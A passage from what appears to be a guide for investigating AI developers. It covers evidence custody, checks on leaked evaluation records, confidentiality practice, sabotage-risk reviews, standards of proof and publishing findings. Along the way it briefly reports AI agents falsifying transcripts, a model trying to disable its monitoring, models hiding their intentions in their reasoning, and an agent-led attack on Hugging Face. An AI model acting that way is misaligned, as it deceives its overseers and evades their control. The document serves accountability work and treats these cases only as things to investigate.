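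**A recorded hash makes later changes to a file detectable.** A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Alabama's subpoena required one for every electronic file. If someone recomputes the hash years later and gets the same code, the file is almost certainly unchanged.

An investigator can show that a file existed by a certain date by giving its hash to a lawyer or a timestamping service that day, but the hash can't show that the file was genuine when it arrived. The investigator shouldn't publish the hash of an original leaked file. If the developer gave each recipient a slightly different copy, it could compute the hash of every copy and find the one that matches.

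**A whistleblower channel should record where each file came from and everyone who handles it.** According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the International Criminal Court requires digital evidence to include a chronological chain of custody, the identity of the source, and details of the original author and recipient. The channel should identify the source by an assigned code instead of a name.

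The protocol distinguishes an evidentiary copy, which nobody alters, from working copies for analysis, and recommends storing them on separate systems. Having separate copies also helps protect the source. A file's metadata (the information it carries about itself) may include the username of whoever downloaded it. The evidentiary copy keeps this metadata, but the investigator can remove the username from the working copy before colleagues see it.

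Only people who need a file for the case should be able to open it. The investigator should set a deletion date on the day the file arrives, suspend it if a lawsuit seems likely, and log who deletes the file, when and why. The protocol repeats the usual advice from IT experts to keep three copies of data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy somewhere else. But every copy of a leaked file has to be protected, so two encrypted copies, one of them with the lawyer, are probably enough.

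### Whether the record is genuine

In January 2026 the technology journalist Casey Newton received an 18-page technical document from someone who claimed to be a software engineer at a food delivery company. This person had already written a very popular Reddit post alleging that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and offered lower pay to the most desperate. Newton describes what happened next in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

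The document, full of charts and formulas, fooled Newton at first. The source had also sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge. Newton gave the photo to Gemini, Google's AI model, which detected a watermark that Google's tools add to images they generate. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company then found mistakes in the document. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source ended the conversation and later deleted the account.

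Some of these checks would be less useful in other cases. The watermark test works only on images from tools that add the watermark, and genuine sources also refuse to give their names. The most widely useful clue was that the document supported every claim in the Reddit post, including some unrelated to the document's supposed subject. Real internal documents rarely fit an allegation so neatly, because people write them for other reasons.

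Metadata can show who created a file, when and with what software, though uploading the file often removes it. Anyone can edit metadata in minutes, so metadata that fits the source's story is only weak support for it. Metadata that contradicts the story is more useful. If a report is dated March but its metadata gives a creation date in June, the investigator should ask why, though the source may simply have exported it again in June.

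**Agreement between systems** is harder to fake. A single test run may leave an entry in the software that schedules computing jobs, a results file and a chat message with the score. The investigator can check whether the times, model version and number of attempts match. But if all three records came from the source, a match shows only that they are consistent, and a forger could achieve that with a language model. An invoice for the same test, obtained directly from the contractor, would be much stronger evidence. Even genuine records can contain false entries. METR reported that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined in the Hugging Face case.

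**Reproduction** is possible if the record concerns a public model. Suppose a document reports that the model completed 18 of 40 tasks. If the investigator repeats the test and gets 15, the results agree well, because two runs of 40 often differ that much by chance. A result of 4 would be a serious conflict, because the difference would be about three and a half times the standard error, a measure of how much two such runs typically differ by chance. Even then, the document might be accurate, since the public model might have safeguards that the tested version lacked.

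Reproducing a figure from a document shows that the figure is plausible, but not that the document is real, because a forger could have run the same test. The investigator should avoid entering questions from a leaked test into the developer's own service, because the developer could search its logs for them. Writing new tasks of the same kind is safer. It is best not to run dangerous biological tests at all.

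An investigator can expose a plausible forgery by **asking questions that can only be answered correctly from a true record**, such as whether the scores for individual tasks add up to the total, or why one run stopped halfway. A forger can invent answers quickly, so the best questions are those whose answers the investigator can check elsewhere. A record is especially convincing if it contains a fact that the developer announces only later, provided that the investigator saved the record's hash before the announcement.

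### Extracts that mislead

A genuine record can still give a false impression. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of trying to switch off its monitoring in any given run. If a developer runs it 400 times, the chance that at least one transcript shows such an attempt is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. A source who passes on that transcript has shown that the model can behave this way, but not how often it does. A model that did it in half its runs could have produced the same transcript, and would call for a very different response.

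The investigator should therefore ask about the surrounding records:

- how many runs there were, and how somebody chose this one
- which version of the model ran, with what settings and safeguards
- the instructions the model received, and what came just before and after the extract
- earlier and later drafts of the document, with reviewers' comments
- any later run of the same test

The source may already have some of these or remember what they contained, but shouldn't go back into the developer's systems to fetch them. The investigator can ask the developer for the rest, in a request broad enough to hide which extract prompted it. If gaps remain, the extract can still count as evidence, but it deserves less weight.

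When a source brings several files, each needs its own checks. Newton points out that Russian military intelligence mixed forged emails with real ones in a leak before the 2017 French presidential election, which made the forgeries more believable.

### How METR protects confidential information

METR stores secrets from several competing developers at once and has published its methods for protecting them. It sorts information into six levels, ranging from public to single-project, and puts the level at the start of document and Slack channel names. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output. They refer to the model by an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Each evaluation also has its own private copy of the analysis code.

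METR's staff rules cover some easily overlooked ways of revealing confidential information. A meeting title can appear on a screen outside the room. Saying that METR doesn't have access to one model also reveals something, because refusing to answer the same question about another model then suggests that it does. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

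A whistleblower channel could easily adopt most of this, using random code names for the case and the developer as well as the source. Apollo Research gives every new project its highest level of secrecy and requires a reason to lower it. A channel might use the same default, because staff often can't tell how sensitive a file is until they have read it.

METR (2026) also describes two security failures that show how well this separation works. In March 2026 attackers got into an app that a researcher had built on a personal cloud server, where a flaw had silently turned off the login check. They stole a key to METR's account for public models and spent about three weeks using credits worth roughly $600,000. The researcher had no access to sensitive data or models, so the attackers couldn't reach any through that server.

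In May METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished results. The database should have contained nothing sensitive, but somebody had put output from non-public models in it. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes that attackers probing its systems at the time didn't get the data. Separation had limited the damage in March, but it failed in May because some records were in the wrong place. A small channel can reduce this risk by keeping its most sensitive files on a computer that never connects to the internet.

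### The 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models carrying out sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. It asked METR to review both the argument and the passages it planned to remove before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) draws on the full text, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, samples of test data and answers from staff.

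METR judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found them small, justified and clearly marked. It also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about differences between models. The public version now notes that Anthropic shared this evidence with METR, but the evidence stayed redacted. METR thought that appropriate, although these were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment of the report's claims. Readers of a redacted report can't normally tell whether the missing passages would change its conclusion, but in this case an outside organisation had read them and could tell readers that the redactions were justified.

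METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that training hadn't rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since doing so might have taught it to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but METR would have relied on it had they not asked for details.

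The checklist came with a clever method for testing the company's answers. METR asked Anthropic to let all its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew one was wrong could object. It also arranged to interview employees who hadn't yet seen the answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview is far too few to test answers on so many subjects.

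METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident about detecting a model that hid its aims without reasoning about them in writing. METR couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. Anthropic also told METR that it had received no internal reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy. This is only mildly reassuring because employees may not use a channel they don't trust. The secrecy agreement allowed Anthropic to review the text before publication, and Anthropic asked for no changes.

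METR has since reviewed other Anthropic risk reports, including one in March 2026 and one in May. An investigator with a leaked document rarely gets this kind of cooperation, but can still send the developer a list of assumptions and ask for the evidence behind each answer.

### A 40-page evaluation report

Suppose a source on a developer's evaluation team offers a 40-page internal report on a model that is now public. According to the report, the model completed 22 of 40 tasks, crossing the company's threshold of 20 for dangerous hacking ability. The developer told the public that the model was below the threshold.

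The investigator should ask the source to take the file to a lawyer before sending anything, since federal trade-secret immunity can cover disclosure to a lawyer. The lawyer computes a hash of the complete file and describes the contents, and together they decide what the investigator needs.

| Pages | Contents | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Summary | Accept page 2, which states that the model crossed the threshold |
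| 4–9 | Method | Accept pages 6–7, which give the model version and define success |
| 10–18 | Results | Accept pages 12–13, which contain the hacking scores and a score on a public coding test |
| 19–27 | Transcripts with working attack code | Leave with the lawyer |
| 28–33 | Architecture and training | Leave with the lawyer |
| 34–38 | Weaknesses in the company's monitoring | Leave with the lawyer |
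| 39 | Reviewers' comments | Accept, with names removed |
| 40 | Distribution list | Leave with the lawyer |

The investigator accepts six pages. If the lawyer thinks it is legally safe, a technically skilled colleague can read most of the other pages at the lawyer's office to check that nothing in them changes the meaning of the six. The colleague doesn't need to see the attack code. If the lawyer advises against handing over any pages, the investigator can ask to read the six at the lawyer's office and take notes.

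The custody record might begin like this:

| Time | Holder | Action | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 10:05 | Lawyer | Received the complete file from source 17 | 9c2e |
| 4 May, 11:30 | Lawyer | Made the six-page extract and sent it to the investigator | 71bd |
| 4 May, 11:50 | Investigator | Confirmed the hash and stored the evidentiary copy | 71bd |
| 4 May, 12:15 | Investigator | Made a working copy without metadata | e05a |

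The extract has a different hash from the complete file, so the lawyer should also sign a note confirming where the six pages came from.

The investigator then needs to establish that the report is genuine, that it concerns the version the developer released, and that no later test changed the result. The coding score on page 13 is a good place to start. Many people run that public test, so repeating it on the released model reveals nothing about the source. A matching score would be strong evidence if the lawyer had recorded the hash before the model's release, when outsiders couldn't have run the test. Here the source came forward after the release, so a forger could have obtained the same score, and a match is much weaker evidence.

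The hacking result, 22 of 40 tasks, is close enough to the threshold of 20 that chance could have put the model over it. A model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time would complete 22 or more of 40 tasks in about 13 per cent of runs. The developer might have repeated the test, got 17, and reported that the model was below the threshold because it had completed 39 of 80. That would be legitimate only if the rule the company had set before the first run allowed scores to be combined. If any single score of 20 or more counted, the model had crossed the threshold regardless of the second run. The reviewers may mention a repeat in their comments on page 39, and the source may remember one.

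The investigator can also ask the developer for the date, model version and result of every hacking evaluation it ran in the three months before release. This would reveal a second run without showing that anyone has the report. If the developer doesn't answer, a former member of the evaluation team or an outside contractor might know.

The investigator could schedule the six pages for deletion a year after the case closes. The lawyer may need to keep the complete file longer, in case the developer sues the source.

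## Reaching a reasonable-cause finding

After checking the records and questioning the witnesses, the investigator must state what the evidence shows. Official bodies that investigate before a trial, or can't hold one, often conclude that there is "reasonable cause to believe" something happened. Laws such as California's SB 53 use the same phrase for the standard a whistleblower must meet to be protected, so it's easy to confuse the two standards.

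The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under many US federal laws. According to its 2022 manual, an employee who reported wire fraud generally needs only a sincere and reasonable belief that the conduct was illegal. OSHA then has to find reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. The employee can be wrong about the fraud and still win, because OSHA decides only whether the employer retaliated.

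Someone investigating an AI developer usually has to decide whether the source's claim is true, such as whether a promised safety test ever ran, even though the source is allowed to be wrong about it. That takes evidence the source may not have seen.

### What the official standards require

The usual standard of proof in American civil courts is the preponderance of the evidence, which means that a fact is more likely true than not. In *Clarification of the Investigative Standard for OSHA Whistleblower Investigations*, Harbin (2015) described OSHA's reasonable-cause standard as "somewhat lower" than this. OSHA could find for an employee if a reasonable judge could do so at a later hearing. Its investigators needed some evidence for every element of the violation and had to consider both sides, but they could leave some conflicts between witnesses to the judge.

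That memo is now in OSHA's archive, marked as possibly out of date. The 2022 manual, still listed among OSHA's *Policy Documents*, keeps the words "somewhat lower" but describes the test differently. The evidence must lead OSHA to believe that retaliation occurred, which the manual equates with a case that "could" succeed at a hearing. These seem to be different tests, since an investigator can think a case might succeed without believing that retaliation occurred.

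The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates workplace discrimination, uses "reasonable cause" for a stronger conclusion. Its *Definitions of Terms* (2020) defines the term as the commission's belief, based on the evidence from its investigation, that discrimination "did occur". That standard sounds at least as demanding as "more likely than not".

The EEOC may once have used "reasonable cause" to mean something else. According to *Standards of Review Applied To Cases Brought Before The Commissioners* (Carnes, 1992), a memo to Maine's Human Rights Commission from its lawyer, both agencies then asked whether a case was worth litigating, which required the employee to have at least an even chance of proving discrimination in court. *EEOC Changes Standards for Finding Violations*, an undated note from the law firm Conti Law, reports that the EEOC later began asking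 whether discrimination was likely to have occurred. The note is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the other two documents.

The US Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, investigates retaliation complaints from FBI employees to determine whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that retaliation occurred. DOJ OIG's *Termination of OIG Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2020), a letter to an FBI employee, shows how demanding this standard can be. The employee had to establish by a preponderance of the evidence that they had made a protected disclosure, that a personnel action followed, and that the disclosure contributed to that action. The FBI could then defeat the claim with clear and convincing evidence, enough to produce a "firm belief", that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

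The office interviewed 18 people and reviewed thousands of documents about ten alleged actions. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the FBI had twice retaliated against the employee by passing them over for a position. For the other personnel actions, it accepted the FBI's defence.

One part of this test is easier to meet than it looks, because the office presumes that the disclosure contributed to the action if the responsible official knew about it and acted soon enough afterwards, generally within two years. Under similar rules, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 might have needed to show only that their internal complaints qualified for protection and that the decision-makers knew of them. OpenAI would then have had to prove its account of their misconduct to a high standard. An outside investigator shouldn't simply adopt this presumption, because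 it is fair only if the employer has a strong reason to produce its evidence, and OpenAI would lose much less by ignoring a nonprofit than by ignoring the office.

UN fact-finding missions vary even more. According to guidance from OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, most have used "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe", and a few have used the "balance of probabilities", meaning more likely than not. The commission on Syria described an incident in its report if it had a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, that the incident had occurred. To identify perpetrators, the Darfur commission needed enough evidence to show that a person "may reasonably be suspected" of involvement in a crime.

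OHCHR classifies a 2010 mission that investigated Israeli attacks on an aid flotilla as using the balance of probabilities. But the mission's members wrote that they had to feel "sure of their conclusions", which is close to how English judges explain the criminal standard to juries. This case shows why missions should explain their standard in the report as well as name it, as OHCHR tells them to.

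Missions must also corroborate what they report, whatever standard they apply. OHCHR advises them to look for two further independent and reliable sources for each piece of information, though one may be enough if the original source is reliable and has direct knowledge.

### The House office without subpoena power

The Office of Congressional Conduct, which reviews allegations against members and staff of the US House of Representatives, is probably the best model for an investigator of AI developers. The House created it in 2008 as the Office of Congressional Ethics and renamed it in 2025 (Straus, *House Office of Congressional Conduct*, 2024). It has no subpoena power, but the Congressional Research Service's *House Office of Congressional Ethics* (2021) lists granting that power as a possible reform.

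The Office of Congressional Conduct's *Rules for the Conduct of Investigations* (2025) set a higher standard for each stage of a case:

1. A "reasonable basis" to believe the allegation, meaning a reason that is reasonable and that the board can put into words, allows a preliminary review of up to 30 days.
2. "Probable cause", enough to give a cautious person a strong suspicion, allows a second review of 45 days, which the board can extend by 14.
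3. A "substantial reason to believe", meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion, allows the board to refer the case to the House Ethics Committee for further review.

"Substantial reason" is probably a weaker standard than it sounds. American courts define "substantial evidence" in almost the same words, and substantial evidence can be less than a preponderance. The phrase can mark the end of one body's work, but the House Ethics Committee also uses it when its own investigators adopt a formal statement of the alleged violation, which starts the most serious part of the Committee's work.

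If the office can't get the information it needs to reach probable cause or a substantial reason to believe, the board may proceed on the next lower standard. The board may separately draw a negative inference from a refusal to cooperate.

| Body | Its phrase | Compared with "more likely than not" | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | Reasonable cause | Somewhat lower | A hearing before a judge, or a lawsuit by the government |
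| EEOC | Reasonable cause | At least equal, on its current definition | An attempt to settle, then possibly a lawsuit |
| Justice Department inspector general, in FBI cases | Reasonable grounds to believe | Equal for the employee's case, higher for the FBI's defence | A decision by another Justice Department office |
| UN missions | Reasonable grounds to believe | Usually lower | Action by governments, prosecutors or courts |
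| House office | Substantial reason to believe | Arguably lower | Further review by the Ethics Committee |

The Delaware Division of Industrial Affairs' *What does “reasonable cause” mean?* defines the term more plainly as "enough evidence to support the claim under the law", which could describe almost any row of this table. An investigator who writes "reasonable cause" without defining it hasn't told readers how strong the evidence is.

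### What a finding does

A reasonable-cause finding means that the evidence is strong enough to require a response from the developer, or to justify a body with stronger powers taking over. It doesn't prove guilt, as the House office's rules state at all three stages. *Findings of Reasonable Grounds to Believe that an FBI Analyst Suffered Reprisal*, the inspector general's public summary of what appears to be the same FBI case, explains that another office in the department makes the final decision and can order a remedy.

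A reasonable-cause finding can be followed by a decision that finds no violation without either being a mistake. In a case summarised by Wisconsin's Department of Workforce Development, a worker asked why one decision had found probable cause to believe that discrimination occurred and a second had found no discrimination. The second hearing had a higher burden of proof, partly different evidence and a different judge.

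A finding can still have large effects. Aksenova and Bergsmo note that several international courts, including those for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, grew out of fact-finding missions and then collected their own evidence. According to Forbush, American courts may admit an EEOC cause finding as evidence, but it doesn't bind them. In a 1991 ruling, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, a trial judge called one such finding "conclusory in the extreme" because the EEOC had never interviewed the woman who complained. A nonprofit's finding would have even less official weight, so its influence would depend almost entirely on the quality of the investigation.

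No organisation seems to issue formal reasonable-cause findings about AI developers. The closest examples are the reports on the Hugging Face hack, which *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers, but METR's report, by agreement, reached no conclusion on OpenAI's safeguards. AIWI tracks anonymous disclosures, but tracking them doesn't establish whether they are true. State attorneys general accuse developers of breaking specific laws, but they do so as parties to lawsuits that a court has to decide.

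### Writing the finding

The House office's findings may contain only four things: facts, a description of the information and witnesses it couldn't get and why, any recommendation for subpoenas, and the relevant rule. This leaves no room for remarks about anyone's character. A finding about an AI developer could follow a similar order:

1. State one allegation in a sentence, with a date.
2. Quote the rule or promise in the version that applied on that date.
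3. Set out the evidence for each part of the allegation.
4. Set out the evidence against it, including the developer's answer and any innocent explanation that remains possible.
5. List what the investigator asked for and didn't get.
6. Define the standard of proof.
7. Give the result.

The second step prevents the common error of calling a danger a violation when no rule or promise applied. "The developer released an unsafe model" may be true and important, but it doesn't name a rule or promise that the developer broke. If there was none, the investigator can still report the danger.

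For the third step, OSHA's manual divides a retaliation case into four parts that an investigator can reuse: the employee engaged in protected activity, the employer knew or suspected it, the employee suffered harm, and the activity was a cause of the harm. An investigator can sometimes infer the employer's knowledge, as in OSHA's example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant with one lathe operator. Similarly, if only one engineer maintains a computing cluster, the employer would probably suspect that engineer of making a complaint about it.

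The fourth step needs some help from the developer. Before its board votes, the House office must give the person under review any exculpatory evidence they don't already have. An AI investigator can do the same, unless the evidence would reveal the source.

Under the EEOC's rule *Reasonable cause determination*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a finding rests only on the evidence the commission obtained and implies nothing about allegations it didn't address. The commission can reconsider most findings, and it notifies both sides when it does.

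### "Not established" and "unfounded"

An allegation that doesn't meet the standard may be false, or the investigator may not have enough evidence. The EEOC puts both outcomes in one category. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No cause determinations* states that such a result doesn't mean the claims have no merit. According to Jackson Lewis, a law firm, the EEOC revised the wording of its dismissal notices partly because it had closed some cases after reading only the charge or the employer's statement.

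A nonprofit should use separate results, because a developer could easily present "no reasonable cause" as proof of innocence:

- "Reasonable cause" means that the evidence meets the stated standard.
- "Not established" means that it doesn't, and that the allegation could still be true.
- "Unfounded" means that good evidence shows the allegation to be false, such as a genuine, dated log of the supposedly missing test.

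A finding of "unfounded" needs its own standard of proof. If an investigator sets the threshold for reasonable cause below 50 per cent, as OSHA's wording seems to allow, an allegation with a 40 per cent chance of being true might meet it, even though the allegation is more likely false than true. To avoid finding the same allegation both supported by reasonable cause and unfounded, the investigator should call an allegation unfounded only on clear and convincing evidence that it is false.

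The House office can also classify a case as "unresolved" when neither further review nor dismissal has the support of at least four board members. A nonprofit should likewise report when its panel splits, because disagreement about good evidence is different from a lack of evidence.

### One allegation at three stages

Suppose someone alleges that a developer released a model on 20 May without first running a cyberattack test it had promised in its safety policy. An archived copy of the policy contains the promise and no applicable exception. The developer has declined to answer, so the remaining question is whether anyone ran the test.

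At first, the investigator has only the account of the engineer, who looked at the job list of the main computing cluster and saw no run in the three months before release. The account is firsthand and specific, but the developer has two other clusters, and the engineer can't see their job lists.

The investigator then finds a former member of the evaluation team who has never spoken to the engineer. Every run of the test, on any cluster, needed this person's approval, and they approved none before leaving the company on 21 May. Their account is independent of the engineer's and also covers the clusters the engineer couldn't see.

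Finally, a third employee's lawyer provides a release checklist dated 19 May, which records the test as "deferred". The investigator checks it and concludes it is genuine. The House office refuses to rely on illegally obtained evidence, so an investigator following that rule would also need to ask how the employee got the checklist.

| Standard | Engineer only | With the second witness | With the checklist |
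|---|---|---|---|
| House office's reasonable basis | Met | Met | Met |
| House office's probable cause | Borderline | Met | Met |
| OSHA's reasonable cause | Borderline | Met | Met |
| UN missions' reasonable grounds | Not normally met | Met | Met |
| House office's substantial reason to believe | Probably not met | Met | Met |
| More likely than not | Not met | Probably met | Met |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Not met | Not met | Possibly met |

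The bodies wrote these standards for other kinds of cases, so reasonable people could disagree about several cells. OSHA's standard is the hardest to apply when the engineer's account is the only evidence. A judge can believe a single witness, but the engineer can't rule out that someone ran the test on another cluster. Even the checklist leaves a small gap, because someone could have run the test on the last evening before release.

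With all three pieces of evidence, the finding might read:

> In its policy of 3 February, the developer promised to run a cyberattack test before each release. We find reasonable cause to believe that it released this model on 20 May without running the test. Reasonable cause means that the allegation is more likely true than not on the evidence we obtained. Two people with direct knowledge, who had not spoken to each other, told us they knew of no run, and a checklist dated 19 May records the test as deferred. We found no evidence of a later run. We asked the developer twice for the dates of all its tests before release, and it declined to answer.

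The allegation that executives knew about the missing test needs a separate finding. Nothing so far shows who read the checklist, so that finding would be "not established".

### Why a percentage can't decide the result

The earlier calculation about witnesses estimated the probability that a test was missing, but the official standards don't set a cut-off above which that probability warrants a finding. Wisconsin DWD's *Definition of probable cause* places probable cause between suspicion and preponderance, and treats it as hard to define precisely.

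A high probability can come from evidence about others. If a survey showed that seven out of ten developers had skipped a promised test, an investigator might start with a 70 per cent probability that the developer under investigation had too. That exceeds the threshold for more likely than not, yet the investigator would have no evidence about that developer's own conduct. The UN missions' formula avoids this problem by requiring a reliable body of information about the incident.

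Allegations with several parts cause another problem. Suppose a finding depends on three independent facts, and the investigator thinks each is 70 per cent likely. Each fact meets the more-likely-than-not standard, but the chance that all three are true is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the combined chance is only about 51 per cent. An investigator who assesses each part separately, as the inspector general does, should therefore also ask whether the whole account is believable.

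A percentage also does not show how thorough the investigation was. An 80 per cent estimate based on two witnesses could fall sharply when the developer produces a log. The same estimate is much less likely to change if the investigator has already asked for the logs of all three clusters and followed up every lead. Percentages can help colleagues see where they disagree, but the published finding should rest on the evidence and the stated standard.

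### How high to set the standard

A low standard can seriously harm the innocent. If an investigator published 100 findings that each had a 40 per cent chance of being true, about 60 would probably be false. Employers' lawyers made a similar complaint about OSHA. The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2015) argued that Harbin's memo had loosened the standard and made it much easier for OSHA to pursue companies. Forbush also warns that an EEOC cause finding can hurt an employer even though it doesn't bind a court.

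OSHA can justify its reasonable-cause standard because an employer can contest the case before a judge, who applies a higher one. A nonprofit can't offer such a hearing. Its report may be the only decision anyone makes about the allegation, and many readers will remember the accusation but not the standard of proof behind it. A nonprofit should therefore normally require an allegation to be more likely true than not, with at least two independent sources for any disputed fact.

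The main argument against a high standard is that the accused often holds the evidence. Jason Zuckerman, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, defended OSHA's approach, arguing that employees lack access to documents and witnesses during an investigation, according to Zuckerman Law. An AI developer has the same advantage over an outside investigator. If the investigator needs the developer's logs to reach a finding, the developer can prevent that finding by not replying.

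The House office lowers its standard of proof by one step when it can't get necessary information, which is a sensible compromise. A nonprofit could do the same by accepting a strong, well-supported suspicion instead of requiring that the claim be more likely than not, provided that it has asked for a specific record that would probably settle the question. The finding should name the record and state that the investigator used the lower standard. In the example, the lower standard might help if the second witness seemed slightly unsure, but it probably wouldn't be enough if the case relied only on the engineer.

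The House office can both lower its standard and draw a negative inference because of the same refusal, which seems too harsh for a nonprofit to copy. An innocent developer may refuse because the log contains trade secrets, and counting that refusal twice could turn a weak case into a finding. The office also has a better basis for its inference, because people who give it documents must certify that they have handed over everything it requested or identify what they withheld, and a deliberate lie can be a federal crime. A nonprofit can ask a developer to sign a similar statement, but lying in it wouldn't carry that criminal penalty.

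The lower standard should apply only to allegations against the developer itself. A manager accused of cancelling the test may have no authority to release the log that would clear them, and may have asked the company to release it. The company's refusal to cooperate does not justify accepting weaker evidence against the manager.

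## Publishing a report that can be checked and answered

Once an investigator has reached a finding, somebody has to decide who will read it. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a slight exaggeration, since outsiders exposed OpenAI's agents on the German wiki and on RubyGems, but it is close enough to the truth to make an independent report valuable. The work usually goes in this order:

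1. Decide whether to publish or to report privately.
2. Remove details that could identify a source.
3. Send the allegations to the people they criticise, with a deadline for replies.
4. Settle redactions with anyone who has a right to request them.
5. Have a lawyer check for defamation and breaches of confidentiality.
6. Publish.
7. Correct mistakes.

The source's details have to come out before the allegations go to the developer, because nobody will read them more closely for clues.

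### Publishing or reporting privately

A private report to a regulator is usually better when publication would do harm, for instance by describing a security flaw that the developer hasn't fixed. It is also better when the evidence supports a suspicion but not a finding, because the regulator may be able to subpoena what is missing, such as a log. A report to an official also generally carries less risk of a defamation suit than publication.

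A private report to the board makes sense if the directors could fix the problem and probably don't know about it. It should be in writing and addressed to named directors, so that none of them can later claim they didn't know.

The drawback of a private report is that the developer can also answer it in private. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes a previously unreported letter in which OpenAI defended its restructuring plan and claimed that employees had supported Sam Altman during the 2023 board crisis because of the company's mission. Once the letter became public, former staff disputed this claim and pointed to financial incentives. If the letter had stayed private, the attorney general might never have heard their side.

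Publishing a report is better than sending it privately when the public has relied on a false statement, or when the report accuses the people who would receive it. Publication can also bring in evidence from strangers. Researchers connected OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems packages only a week after the wiki findings appeared.

An investigator can also give the full report to a regulator or the board and set a date for publishing a shorter version. Without a date, a board can consider a report indefinitely. Similarly, security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

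### Removing what identifies the source

The earlier test, which counts how many people fit every detail already disclosed, has to cover the whole draft, including its tables and exhibits. A colleague who hasn't worked on the case should then try to name the source from the draft alone. The source should approve any passage that uses their information.

Paraphrasing a source's words makes them harder to trace, but readers need to know which words are the investigator's. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face hack puts paraphrased excerpts from the agents' reasoning in curly brackets, and uses angle brackets where the investigators weren't sure what the original meant. METR did this because OpenAI had limited the number of verbatim excerpts, but the convention would work equally well for a human source.

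### The right of reply

The investigator should write separately to the developer and to each person readers could recognise from the report. A company and a manager accused of cancelling a safety test, for example, may disagree about who cancelled it, and the company's press office doesn't represent the manager.

Each letter should contain the allegations in nearly the words the report will use, a summary of the evidence without anything that could identify the source, and the deadline. It needn't include the whole draft, because the full text would give the developer more material for a leak investigation and invite it to negotiate over tone.

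No deadline suits every case. Ten working days seems fair for a question that one log could answer. The few hours that reporters sometimes allow are too short for any technical question. The investigator can grant more time if the developer names the record it is looking for and the date it expects to have it. An imminent danger may justify a much shorter deadline.

A developer that is given notice of a report might publish its own version first, look for the source or ask a court to stop publication. An investigator can prepare for all of this by saving the public evidence and consulting a lawyer before sending notice. These risks rarely justify publishing without giving the developer any chance to reply.

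Suppose that in the earlier example of the missing cyberattack test, the developer replies on the ninth day that a contractor ran a shortened version three days before the release, and encloses the results. The investigator confirms this with the contractor but finds that the developer had promised the full version in its policy. The investigator then revises the finding to state that the developer ran a shorter test than it had promised. This accusation is milder and more accurate, but it is also new, so the developer should get a few days to answer it.

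The report should print the reply next to the finding it concerns, and in full in an appendix if it is long.

### Redaction statements

A redaction statement tells readers whether anyone removed material from a report and whether the removals matter. The one on the title page of METR's August report says that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

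OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information, and the two sides tried to agree on how to describe each removal. If they couldn't agree on how to describe an important one, METR would say in the statement that something important was missing. Because METR was free to say so, readers have some reason to trust the reassurance it gave instead.

The statement covers only METR's own conclusions, not how much OpenAI removed. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also removed some figures about the transcripts, part of one agent's name, and context about how it had trained and used the main model behind the attack. METR marks these places in the text. The missing training context could matter a great deal to someone who wants to know why the model behaved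 as it did, but METR had agreed not to investigate that question, so the gap didn't affect its conclusions.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

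Readers of the October summary therefore can't tell whether a subject is missing because the evaluators had nothing to report or because OpenAI removed it. The evaluators did disclose the restriction, so readers at least know not to take a missing subject as a sign that nothing was wrong.

There is a decent argument for keeping the details of a monitoring system's weaknesses secret here, since they would help anyone trying to evade it. That argument hardly applies to the number of redactions or to whether the evaluators thought they mattered. An attacker would learn nothing useful from the sentence "OpenAI removed six passages, and none of them changes our conclusions".

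The October terms also don't show that OpenAI became stricter after August. The pilot began on 21 July, eight days before METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the hack investigation, so the company may well have accepted both arrangements in the same month. METR's publication terms have varied widely from one project to another:

| Work | What METR could publish | The developer's control |
|---|---|---|
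| Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Nothing by right | Secrecy agreement covering all of the work |
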